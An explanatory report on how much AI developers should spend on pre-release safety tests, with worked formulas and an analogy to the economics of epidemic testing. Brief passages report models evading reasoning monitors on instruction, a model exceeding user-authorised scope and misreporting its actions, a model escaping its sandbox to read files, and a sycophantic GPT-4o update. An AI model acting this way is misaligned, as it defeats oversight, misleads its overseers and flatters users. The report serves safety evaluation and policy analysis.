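# How much to spend on AI safety tests: weighing the cost of each test against the severe incidents it prevents

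## What is being decided and the terms needed

A pre-deployment test checks an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The large AI companies run many such tests on their most capable models and sometimes hold a model back because of the results. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

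Testing takes money and time, and a developer can always write another thousand questions, hire another ten experts, or rerun every test on a newer version of the model. So before releasing a model, the developer has to decide when to stop testing. One rule from economics is to continue until the next test costs as much as the expected harm it prevents. Epidemic models use the same reasoning when they compare the price of a test for infection with the cost of treating the cases it prevents.

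A developer can delay a model's release as well as pay for tests. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed its newest model by six weeks to give its researchers time to develop new protections. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left open a further delay if the company was not satisfied with progress by January.

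### What the tests consist of

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for the risk that AI will be misused in weapons-making and hacking: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

An automated assessment gives the model questions or tasks and scores its responses. Some assessments are multiple-choice, and others are agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes both kinds. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.) One test consists of virology questions that include images. Two others are long tasks on designing a way to acquire a pathogen, from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these two tasks,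 and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

Tests can measure how a model behaves as well as what it is able to do. In some tests, OpenAI instructs a model to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could do this when instructed to.

In red-teaming, people who know a dangerous field act as adversaries and try to get the model to behave harmfully. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had hired only the third chemist, the chemistry result would have been quite different, which is one reason to run the same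 test more than once.

Red-teaming also rarely shows how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do, and more red-teaming would not fix that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. An uplift trial supplies that baseline. Researchers give one group of participants the AI system and another group only web search, then ask both to complete the same task, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol. They estimate what the system adds by comparing the two groups' results. The estimate depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks the researchers choose.

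The same examination can also apply to different versions of one model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of test in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Some tests measure the model's greatest capability before the developer adds safeguards, and others measure how well the safeguards hold. Safeguard tests need repeating when the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. The taxonomy leaves the depth and frequency of testing to later briefs. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is more relevant to budgeting because it covers how to choose which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation.

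In this report, one test means one run or one paid unit, whether that is a pass through a question set, an expert's engagement, or a trial. These differ greatly in what they involve, so the number of tests means little without the type of test.

### A test works only through what it changes

A safety test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result by fixing the model, restricting it or not releasing it.

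Two internal evaluations changed OpenAI's plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but that it did worse than its predecessor on both evaluations. One was about staying within the scope the user had authorised, and the other was about reporting the actions it had taken. Kanchwala describes the release as cancelled, while Beaumont describes it as delayed.

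A test result can also change a release without stopping it. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, but OpenAI released it with restrictions. According to The Next Web (2026), the model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, safety systems can halt work that looks like offensive hacking, and business customers can't use the model until an administrator turns it on.

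Mythos 5.1's high scores on two pathogen tasks changed little, because they confirmed what Anthropic had already assumed. As a precaution, Anthropic had been treating its earlier models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it had the matching protections in place. Anthropic says openly that it may skip uplift trials and other laborious investigations for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

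A test can prevent losses only if its result could change the developer's decision, which is a sound economic reason to skip tests that are unlikely to change it. However, the developer has to guess the result before deciding whether to pay for the test, and a test is most valuable when that guess is wrong.

### Expected value and the next test

The expected value of an uncertain loss is its size multiplied by its probability. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected loss is $100,000. On any one release the harm is either nothing or $1 billion, and $100,000 is the average over a very large number of similar releases. The developer can compare this average with the price of a test.

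Suppose each test on the developer's list costs $10,000, the first test averts half of that $100,000, and each later test averts half of the remainder.

| Test | Cost | Expected loss it averts | Net effect of this test | Net effect of all tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $50,000 | +$40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $25,000 | +$15,000 | $55,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $12,500 | +$2,500 | $57,500 |
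| 4 | $10,000 | $6,250 | −$3,750 | $53,750 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $3,125 | −$6,875 | $46,875 |

The third column gives the marginal benefit of each test, which is the expected loss that adding the test averts. The marginal cost is the amount the test adds to total spending, here always $10,000. The marginal rule is to keep testing until the marginal benefit of the next test is no greater than its marginal cost. A developer following this rule buys the third test, which averts $12,500, but not the fourth, which would avert $6,250.

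Totals and averages can hide tests that cost more than they avert. All five tests together cost $50,000 and avert $96,875, an average of $19,375 per test, which is almost twice the price of each. But the first test accounts for more than half of the benefit, and the last two cost $20,000 and avert only $9,375. A developer who asked only whether the whole programme paid for itself could continue the halving pattern to a ninth test. By then it would have spent $90,000 to avert about $99,800, a net gain of about $9,800, compared with $57,500 after the third test.

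The best stopping point is therefore where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. One more test averts more than it costs only before that point. In the table the two are never exactly equal, because you can't run a fraction of a test and the price of a test falls between the benefit of the third and that of the fourth.

The argument assumes that each test prevents fewer severe incidents than the one before. This is usually reasonable, since a sensible developer runs the most informative tests first and finds the easy flaws early. The assumption can fail if, for example, a cheap automated screen prevents almost no incidents by itself but helps the red team decide where to look. The developer should then weigh the combined cost of the screen and the red-teaming against the incidents they prevent together, or it will stop testing too soon.

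Five quantities stand behind a table like this:

- The marginal cost of a test, *c*, is what one more test adds to total spending. Money that the developer has already spent on building the test does not count.
- The flaw probability, *p*, is the probability, before testing, that the system has a severe flaw: a property that would cause a severe incident if the developer released the system unchanged. A severe incident is an event in which a released AI system causes large harm, such as deaths or very large financial damage.
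- The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that one test reveals a severe flaw that is present.
- The repair probability, *r*, is the chance that, once a test has found the flaw, the developer removes it or someone stops the release.
- The incident loss, *L*, is the total harm of a severe incident, in money.

In the example, *c* is $10,000, *p* is one in 10,000, *L* is $1 billion, and *d* is one half for every test, including the later ones that look for a flaw the earlier ones missed. The table also assumes that *r* is 1, so no flaw reaches the public once a test has found it. If the developer dealt with only half of the flaws it found, the first test would avert $25,000, the second $12,500 and the third $6,250, and the rule would justify two tests instead of three. That developer may well do more good by spending money on dealing with the flaws it finds than on a third test.

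### How much to test, and whether to release

The marginal rule applies only to whether further tests are worth their price. Even when they are not, whether the system is safe enough to release is a separate judgement.

In the example, $12,500 of expected loss remains after the third test. Whether that is tolerable depends on the benefits of the release and on who would bear the harm, and the table includes neither. Suppose the model also carries $5 million of expected loss from flaws that no test on the list can reveal. The table would stay the same, because none of the tests averts any of that loss. The developer should still stop testing after the third test, but releasing the model might be quite wrong.

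A developer can realistically run out of useful tests while a good deal of risk remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in the world. Some harms appear only after release, and pre-deployment testing cannot anticipate every way a system may fail.

The two questions can also have different answers in the opposite case. If an incident could do only trivial harm, it may be reasonable to release a system with hardly any testing.

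Developers decide whether to release a model even if they never calculate a testing budget. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An outside tester had also seen the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, disclosed it and released the model. Any disagreement with that decision would be about how much risk is acceptable, which more tests would not necessarily settle.

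According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the developer both to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk it identifies and to determine whether that risk is acceptable.

### The two decision makers

The first decision maker is the developer, which chooses the tests, pays for most of them and sets the release date. It also knows the most about the model. The second is the regulator, which may demand tests, check the developer's account of them or forbid a release.

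American states have so far mostly asked for disclosure. Under California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as combining flexibility with independent accountability. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under an approach like California's, companies still largely choose how much testing to do.

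A bill under negotiation in the US Senate in September 2026 would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. The blocking power would affect *r* more directly than it would affect the number of tests. If a developer found a severe flaw and the regulator learned of it, the regulator could block the model's release.

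## How epidemic models weigh the cost of tests against the cost of treatment

During an epidemic, a health service pays for tests that find infected people and for the care of people who fall seriously ill. Spending more on tests can reduce the bill for care, because people who know they are infected can stay away from others. Economists and epidemiologists built many models of this trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic.

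Furno (2020), in *The Testing Multiplier*, simulated an outbreak of a new disease among 50,000 people over 350 days. The government's health spending on any one day is:

spending = c_T × T + c_S × S

Here c_T is the price of a test, T is the number of tests that day, c_S is the cost of treating one severely ill person for a day, and S is the number of severely ill people. A test costs $25 and a day of treatment costs $300. A day with 1,000 tests and 200 severely ill people therefore costs $25,000 + $60,000 = $85,000.

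### From a test to a smaller treatment bill

The health service always tests people with severe symptoms, because a flu-like illness with similar symptoms is also going round and doctors need to know which disease they are treating. The government decides how many more tests to run each day. These go first to people with mild symptoms and then, if any are left, to people with none.

A test misses 25% of infections, and the result takes a day. People who test positive go into isolation, which is 90% effective. On average, testing an infected person prevents about two-thirds of the risk that person would have posed to others after the result came back (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675). Each infection has a 30% chance of becoming severe, so fewer new infections also mean fewer people to treat at $300 a day. The other 70% cause mild symptoms or none and cost the government nothing to treat.

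Furno checked the testing part of the model against two neighbouring Italian regions in early 2020. Lombardy at first followed national guidance and tested only people with severe symptoms, while Veneto also tested people with mild symptoms and traced their contacts. Widening testing in the model reproduced Veneto's differences from Lombardy: more tests per person, a smaller share of positive results, and a lower death rate among detected cases. This is decent evidence that the simulated test data resemble real test data, but it isn't evidence about costs. The lower death rate also doesn't show that testing saved lives, because counting more mild cases lowers the rate even if just as many people die.

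### When a test pays for itself

Furno doesn't calculate a break-even point, but the parameters are enough to do so. Severe symptoms last 11 days on average in people who recover and five days in the 15% who die. The average severe case therefore lasts 0.85 × 11 + 0.15 × 5 = 10.1 days and costs about $3,030 to treat, as much as 121 tests. If treatment is the only cost that matters, testing pays for itself when it prevents at least one severe case for every 121 tests. Since 30% of infections become severe, the average infection costs about $909 to treat, and testing has to prevent one infection for every 36 tests to break even.

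Whether testing can do that depends mostly on what share of the people tested are infected. Early in the outbreak, an infected person in the model passes the disease to about 0.275 people a day, so isolating someone with a week of infectiousness left prevents about 1.7 infections. If 2% of the people tested are infected, 36 tests find about 0.54 infections and prevent about 0.94 more, which is close to breaking even. If only 0.2% are infected, preventing the same number takes ten times as many tests.

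That estimate is rough. It leaves out the further infections each new case would have caused, so it understates the benefit of testing. It also ignores the chance that some of the people spared would have caught the disease from someone else, which overstates the benefit.

Real programmes can cost much more than $909 for each infection they prevent. *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a systematic review, includes an American study in which home antigen tests cost about $8,261 per infection prevented and about $1.5 million per death prevented. Savings on treatment could not cover that cost. The review still lists home testing as better than no intervention, which makes sense only if preventing a death is worth much more than the cost of treating the patient.

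### Testing multipliers

The government in the model also takes 30% of what people produce in taxes. A healthy person produces $175 a day in normal times. An epidemic reduces output because some people are ill, isolated or dead, and others work less to avoid infection. Testing can therefore affect the public finances even if it has little effect on the treatment bill.

Furno measures these effects with two multipliers. The output multiplier is the change in total output over about a year, compared with running no extra tests, divided by the extra spending on tests. If $2 million of extra testing raises output by $5 million, the output multiplier is 2.5. The surplus multiplier uses the change in the government's budget balance instead of the change in output. Testing pays for itself if this multiplier is zero. If it is −0.4, every dollar of testing adds 40 cents to the deficit.

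With the parameters above, the output multiplier, averaged over many simulated epidemics, is above 1 at every level of testing. The average surplus multiplier is positive at most levels and negative at very high ones, but it never falls below −1, so on average, testing recovers at least part of its cost. When the government runs few tests, chance strongly affects how the epidemic develops, and in some simulations extra testing lowers output.

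The results are less favourable for three other diseases, which Furno invented by changing one feature of the original disease at a time. The last two columns of the table show the same break-even calculation for each.

| Disease | What differs | Average treatment cost of a severe case | Tests that cost as much as one severe case | Tests that cost as much as one infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | $3,030 | 121 | 36 |
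| "Unstoppable" | Spreads faster (0.475 instead of 0.275) | $3,030 | 121 | 36 |
| "Less-lethal" | 1% of severe cases die instead of 15% | $3,282 | 131 | 39 |
| "Never-ending" | Symptoms last 15 days longer | $7,530 | 301 | 90 |

For these diseases, the output multiplier is positive on average when the government tests a sizeable share of the population every day, but it can be negative when the government tests fewer people. The break-even figures do not show this. In terms of treatment costs, a test is much better value against the "never-ending" disease than against the original one, because each severe case it prevents would have cost more than twice as much to treat.

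Better technology usually raises the multiplier. For the original disease, more accurate tests, cheaper tests, faster results and stricter isolation all raise it. But where the multiplier is negative, a cheaper test can lower it further, because each dollar buys more of the testing that reduces output.

### How a little testing can lower output

Extra testing can lower output by frightening people. People in the model don't know how dangerous the new disease is, so they use published test results to estimate their risk of dying from it. This perceived risk is the share of detected cases that have ended in death, multiplied by their estimated chance of infection, which is 0.275 times the number of detected active infections per person. As perceived risk rises, people go out less and work less, with work falling to (1 + perceived risk)^−1000 of its normal amount.

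Suppose the health service has detected 1,000 cases among the 50,000 people. Of these, 150 have died and 300 are still infected. The perceived risk of dying is 0.15 × 0.275 × 300/50,000, or about 0.025%, and people work 78% as much as usual. Then a round of extra tests finds another 300 active infections, all mild or without symptoms. The death rate among detected cases falls from 15% to 11.5%, but the number of known active infections doubles, so the perceived risk rises to about 0.038%. People now work only 68% as much as usual, and the population produces roughly $850,000 less a day, although nobody is sicker than before the tests.

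Isolating those 300 people will reduce later infections. If the government tests enough people, infections drop quickly, perceived risk falls and output recovers. If it tests only a few more people, the epidemic keeps spreading while the published figures look more alarming. Even then, health improves, because isolation prevents some infections and frightened people prevent more by staying at home.

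Furno looked for this link between perceived risk and economic activity in American data from January to September 2020, measuring activity with indices of people's movements, such as trips to work. Activity was lower where reported cases and deaths implied a higher risk, even when Furno compared counties in the same state in the same week, which mostly removes the effect of statewide lockdowns. The data support the idea that people respond to reported risk, but they don't show directly that extra testing reduced activity.

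The effect also depends on people having no better source of information than the tests. If they could see the true state of the epidemic, more testing would always help the economy in this model. The output multiplier can still be negative in another version, where people gradually learn how deadly the disease is but still rely on tests to know how many people are currently infected.

How the government publishes test results can matter as much as the number of tests. In a version of the model with parameters for COVID-19 in the United States, the government publishes either one death rate for everyone or separate rates for people under and over 65. Separate rates reduce output losses by as much as 50% and deaths by as much as 30%. Older people take more care, while younger people, who do most of the work, learn that their risk is low and keep working. When Furno swapped the risks so that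 the disease was deadlier for the young, separate rates still reduced deaths but slightly increased output losses.

### Why the multipliers do not give a testing budget

These results don't show how many tests a government should run. The spending equation adds up the costs of each level of testing that Furno simulates, but Furno doesn't calculate which level has the lowest total. Minimising that total would be a poor goal in any case, because it puts no value on lives. Treatment for a severely ill patient costs an average of $3,300 if the patient recovers and $1,500 if the patient dies, so a death adds less to the treatment bill than a recovery does.

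The multipliers are also averages over a whole programme. As with the five AI tests earlier, the average can be good even when some later tests return less than they cost.

At small scales the opposite problem can arise, because early tests can do less good than later ones. Suppose the first $1 million of testing lowers output by $2 million because it frightens people, and the next $9 million raises output by $30 million. A government that asked only whether the next small batch of tests would pay for itself would never start, and would miss a gain of $28 million for $10 million of spending. The government therefore also has to compare whole programmes of different sizes.

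The government's largest cost in this model is lost tax revenue, not treatment. When the health service tests only people with severe symptoms, output falls by about 15% over the year and the deficit grows by about 5% of normal output. With a tax rate of 30%, lost tax revenue accounts for about 4.5 of those 5 percentage points, and treatment and testing account for the rest. Comparing a test that costs $25 with a day of treatment that costs $300 therefore leaves out most of the government's loss. It also leaves out an even larger loss to the public, since people normally keep the other 70% of what they produce.

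### Models that choose how much to test

Other researchers have searched for the best testing policy. Their answers differ a good deal, mainly because they count different costs and make different assumptions about who takes the tests.

In a master's thesis on Kazakhstan, *Nonlinear modeling of COVID-19 and the significance of testing*, Kali (2022) looked for the testing rate that minimises the government's costs over 700 days, counted as PCR tests (laboratory tests for the virus) plus hospital treatment, minus tax revenue. A PCR test costs 7,200 tenge and treating a patient costs 680,000 tenge, so treating one patient costs as much as about 94 tests. That is not far from the 121 tests per severe case in Furno's model.

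The cheapest policy was to test exposed people, meaning those who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on, as often as possible. Also testing people who had not caught the virus was not worth the money. A daily test for all 19 million people in Kazakhstan would cost about 138 billion tenge, as much as treating 200,000 hospital patients, and nearly all of those tests would come back negative. If every test went to an infected person, testing would be worth almost any price.

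Real health services don't know in advance who is infected. Kali acknowledges this and suggests that Ashyq, Kazakhstan's tracing system, could help find exposed people. The result therefore supports targeting tests well more than running as many as possible. It also shares a weakness with the treatment-only calculation, since both count a death only as lost tax revenue for the government.

Du, Pandey and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative cost-effectiveness of SARS-CoV-2 testing strategies in the USA*, counted more of the costs. They compared eight plans for testing everyone in the United States with the existing practice of testing some of the people who had symptoms. The plans differed in how often people took a test (from daily to every 28 days) and in whether people who tested positive isolated, together with their households, for one week or two. For each plan the researchers calculated:

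net benefit = (value of a year of life × years of life saved) − (extra cost of tests + extra lost wages + extra hospital costs)

In one epidemic model, researchers valued a year of life at $100,000 and priced a rapid test at $5. Hospital costs usually count as a saving, because testing prevents admissions. More testing can raise or lower lost wages, because it sends more people into isolation at first but may prevent later infections.

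The team simulated 150 days of the epidemic 1,000 times for each plan and picked the plan that most often had the highest net benefit. They repeated this for different speeds of transmission, measured by how many people the average infected person infects. The last column of the table gives the price per test above which existing practice was better than all eight plans.

| People infected by each case | Best interval between tests | Isolation | Share of runs in which another plan did better | Highest worthwhile price per test |
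|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 28 days | 1 week | 65% | $75 |
| 1.3 | 14 days | 1 week | 69% | $175 |
| 1.5 | 7 days | 1 week | 72% | $325 |
| 1.8 | 7 days | 1 week | 62% | $475 |
| 2.2 | 7 days | 2 weeks | 43% | $400 |
| 3.0 | 1 day | 2 weeks | 18% | $275 |

The best amount of testing rises with the speed of the epidemic. The highest price worth paying for a test rises at first and then falls, probably because there are few infections to prevent when the virus spreads slowly, and testing can't easily contain it when it spreads very fast.

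A government could be fairly sure from these results that it should test more, but not whether to test people every two weeks or every four. A $5 test cost far less than the highest worthwhile price at every speed of spread in the table. But when the virus spread slowly, some other plan beat the winning plan in well over half of the runs, so several plans must have been about equally good.

Testing everyone once every 28 days would still take about 12 million tests a day. Weekly testing at $5 a test would cost up to $35 billion over the 150 days, equal to about 350,000 years of life valued at $100,000 each. Lauren Ancel Meyers, who led the work, said in UT Austin News' *Repeated Testing for COVID-19 is Vital, Economic and Public Health Analysis Shows* that the country would be better off economically in the end despite "intimidating upfront costs".

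Du and colleagues found that when each case infected 2.2 others, the best interval between tests fell from a week to a day if people isolated only partially after a positive result, even though each test then prevented fewer infections. Infections multiply, so poor isolation leaves more of them for later tests to find. In the AI example earlier, by contrast, a developer that dealt with fewer of its flaws had reason to buy fewer tests.

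Russo (2025), in *Testing policies during an epidemic*, looked for the testing policy that minimised the combined loss from deaths, lost output and the cost of tests. The options were to test people at random, test volunteers, trace and test the contacts of known cases, or test only people whose symptoms worsen. Contact tracing usually did best when laboratories also used group testing, in which they mix samples from several people and test each person separately only if the mixture is positive. In the main simulation, this combination halved deaths and reduced the loss of output by 34%. When tests were expensive or laboratories could process only a few, testing only people whose symptoms had worsened was better.

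With group testing, the cost of testing each person depends on how common the infection is. By the formula Russo uses, if 1% of people would test positive, the best group size is 11 and laboratories need about one test for every five people. If 10% would test positive, the best group size is four and laboratories need about three tests for every five people. Wider testing tends to lower the share of positive results, so testing one more person can become cheaper as a programme grows. In *Cost effective reproduction number based strategies for reducing deaths from COVID-19*, by contrast, the cost of testing includes a term that grows with the square of the amount of testing, so each further test costs more than the last. In Furno's model, each test costs $25 however many the government buys.

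Fear also works differently in Russo's model. When tests reveal more infections, people cut back on social activities but still go to work unless they are in quarantine or hospital. Fear therefore slows the epidemic without directly lowering output, which favors policies that find many cases. In Furno's model, fear also keeps people away from work. Whether bad news from testing harms the economy thus depends heavily on which activities people give up, and neither model establishes which those are.

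Planners can also decide how much to test without using prices. In *Modeling and Control of Epidemics through Testing Policies*, Niazi, Kibangou and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to French data from the start of the pandemic and calculated the smallest number of daily tests that would stop infections from growing. France would have needed about 147,000 tests a day from 1 March 2020. The model predicts that this would have reduced deaths by 74% and the peak number of intensive care patients by 35%. The required number rises exponentially as the start is delayed. In a shorter paper on the same model, *Effective Testing Policies for Controlling an Epidemic Outbreak*, Niazi, Kibangou and colleagues (2021) call 147,000 tests a day "quite feasible", but they don't compare the cost with the value of the lives saved.

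Niazi and colleagues also considered a country that uses a fixed stockpile of tests at a constant daily rate until none are left. Testing too quickly uses up the stockpile early and leads to a large second wave, while testing too slowly allows a large first wave. The best rate makes the two peaks equally high, because at any other rate the country could lower the higher peak by testing a little faster or slower. The calculation needs no price for a test or a hospital bed, since the number of tests is fixed, but each test used in the first wave leaves one fewer for the second.

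## The same rule written for AI safety tests

A safety test on an AI model, like a test for infection, costs a small, certain amount and offers a chance to find a problem while it is still cheap to deal with. The table below matches the parts of the two problems. The epidemic figures come from Furno's model, except the 2%, which is the share of people infected in the earlier break-even calculation. The AI figures come from an invented example used throughout the rest of this section.

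| Epidemic | Figure | AI release | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person tested | One of 50,000 | Model tested | The only one |
| Infected share of the people tested | 2% | Flaw probability, *p* | 5% |
| Chance that a test detects an infection | 75% | Detection probability, *d* | 1 in 1,000 |
| Isolation after a positive test | 90% effective | Repair or a halted release, *r* | 80% |
| Severe case | 30% of infections | Severe incident | Certain if the flaw is released |
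| Treatment cost of a severe case | $3,030 | Incident loss, *L* | $1 billion |
| Price of a test | $25 | Marginal cost of a test, *c* | $1,000 |

Isolation and repair match well because both work only on problems that a test has found, and both can fail. Cancelling a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is like complete isolation. Patching a model and releasing it is more like Furno's 90% isolation, because the patch may not work.

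The comparison between the person and the model is less close. A health service usually gives many people one test each, and its tests become less productive as it moves from people with symptoms to people without. A developer instead runs many tests on one model, and later tests are less productive because an earlier one may already have found the flaw.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An epidemic produces thousands of severe cases, so the average cost per case is stable even though some patients stay in hospital much longer than others. A health service can multiply that average by the expected number of cases to get a usable forecast. Severe AI incidents are too few for this method to work. In the invented example, the expected loss without testing is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, but the actual loss will be either zero or the full $1 billion, which is itself a guess.

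Losses might average out over many AI systems if the systems failed separately, but there is reason to doubt that they do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a 2026 study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. Its framework predicts that this shared part of the risk remains however many agents there are. It is not yet known whether the same happens outside finance.

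Infection also takes time to spread from person to person, while an AI flaw is present in every copy of the model from the start. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fairly mild case. In April 2025 the company's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

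The flaw reached ChatGPT's users in about a day, and OpenAI could withdraw it almost as quickly. A virus takes longer to spread, and a health service can't withdraw it. The AI calculation is therefore simpler than Furno's simulation, since there is no chain of later infections to add up. But the faster spread also makes a missed flaw more dangerous, because there may be no small early outbreak to serve as a warning. A second copy of the model is also a weak safeguard. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability.

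Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can spread defects in a way that is closer to infection. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the smaller models risk inheriting the larger model's exploitable defects. Repairing the original would not repair models that other people had already distilled from it.

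Published test results can change people's behaviour. In Furno's model, bad news frightens people into working less. Businesses could likewise supervise an AI model more closely or avoid it after bad results, and trust it with more important work after good ones, which would raise *L*.

Attackers can react as well. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, modelled an attacker who sees how much a defender has invested in finding and repairing flaws, then decides how hard to search for one. If the defender has invested enough, the attacker doesn't search. Below that level, better testing can at first make the attacker search harder to keep up with the defender, but this never raises the chance of a successful attack. The formula in the next part leaves out all of these reactions.

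### Deriving the number of tests

Suppose a model has a severe flaw with probability *p*. If nobody tests it, the expected loss is *pL*.

One test misses the flaw with probability 1 − *d*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. The developer then deals with the flaw with probability *r*. Multiplying these together gives:

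expected loss averted = *p r L* (1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*)

After *n* tests, one more matters only if all the earlier ones missed the flaw and this one finds it. Its marginal benefit is therefore:

marginal benefit = *p r L d* (1 − *d*)^*n*

For the first test, *n* is zero, so the benefit is *p r L d*. Each later test is worth 1 − *d* times as much as the one before. The table of five tests at the start of this report uses this formula with *d* equal to one half.

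The marginal rule is to stop when the marginal benefit has fallen to *c*. Setting the two equal gives (1 − *d*)^*n* = *c* / (*p r L d*), and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* = ln(*p r L d* / *c*) / −ln(1 − *d*)

When *d* is small, −ln(1 − *d*) is almost exactly *d*, so the best number of tests is approximately:

*n\** = (1/*d*) ln(*p r L d* / *c*)

The fraction inside the logarithm is the value of the first test divided by its price. If the first test is worth less than it costs, the logarithm is negative and the best number of tests is zero.

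The same mathematics appears in search theory, the study of how to look for a hidden object. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) considers a search in which the chance of finding the object rises with effort along the smooth version of this curve. The best amount of effort at each place is also a logarithm divided by the detection rate, and it is zero where the object is too unlikely to be. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists this exponential curve among the most frequently used. Its common use makes it a reasonable starting point, but isn't evidence that AI tests follow it. Other curves give different stopping rules.

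### A worked example

The invented model from the first table has *p* = 5%, *r* = 0.8, *L* = $1 billion, *d* = 1 in 1,000 and *c* = $1,000.

Testing could avert at most *p r L* = 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $40 million. The first test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw if it is there, so it is worth $40,000, which is 40 times its price. The best number of tests is 1,000 × ln(40), or about 3,690, and the budget is about $3.7 million.

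The next table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Value of the first test | Tests to buy | Budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | 3,689 | $3.7 million | $11 million |
| *L* is $10 billion | $400,000 | 5,991 | $6.0 million | $101 million |
| *c* is $10,000 | $40,000 | 1,386 | $13.9 million | $20 million |
| *d* is 1 in 100 | $400,000 | 599 | $0.6 million | $10.1 million |
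| *d* is 1 in 10,000 | $4,000 | 13,863 | $13.9 million | $20 million |
| *d* is 1 in 100,000 | $400 | 0 | $0 | $50 million |

Each tenfold increase in the incident's cost adds only $2.3 million to the budget, because the budget grows with the logarithm of that cost. Even for a $1 trillion incident, the budget would be only $10.6 million. After a few thousand tests, the developer would very probably have found the flaw if these tests could find it, so further tests would add little.

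The price of a test matters more. When it rises tenfold, the developer buys 62% fewer tests, but the budget still nearly quadruples. The budget can't keep rising with the price, though. If *x* is the value of the first test divided by its price, the budget equals *p r L* × ln(*x*)/*x*, which is largest when *x* is about 2.72. The budget therefore never exceeds about 37% of *p r L*, or $14.7 million here. It peaks when a test costs about $14,700, then falls to zero when a test costs $40,000.

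By contrast, a test that is ten times better at finding the flaw cuts the budget to $0.6 million and leaves slightly less risk than before. A small testing budget can therefore be a sign of very good tests, and a large one of expensive or weak tests.

For small changes around the original figures, raising *L* by 1% raises the budget by about 0.27%. Raising *c* by 1% raises it by 0.73%, and raising *d* by 1% lowers it by 0.73%. A developer who wants a better budget should therefore usually estimate *d* and *c* before arguing about whether an incident would cost $1 billion or $2 billion. But closer to the point where testing stops being worthwhile, when the first test is worth less than about seven times its price, *L* matters more than *c* or *d*. The variables *p* and *r* affect the budget as much as *L* does because they enter the formula in the same way.

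How fast the budget grows with the loss also depends on the model. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best spending on AI security grows with the square root of the breach loss. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if the speed of repair is fixed, doubling the loss quadruples the best rate of discovery, until there is enough testing to deter the attacker. But both models have a range in which the best extra spending is exactly zero, so the threshold is a much more general result than the logarithm.

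#### The risk that remains

The last column of the table includes risk that further tests cannot remove. In the original example, $1 million of the remaining $11 million comes from the chance that all 3,690 tests miss the flaw. The other $10 million stays the same however many tests the developer buys, because it comes from the 20% chance that the developer finds the flaw and fails to deal with it.

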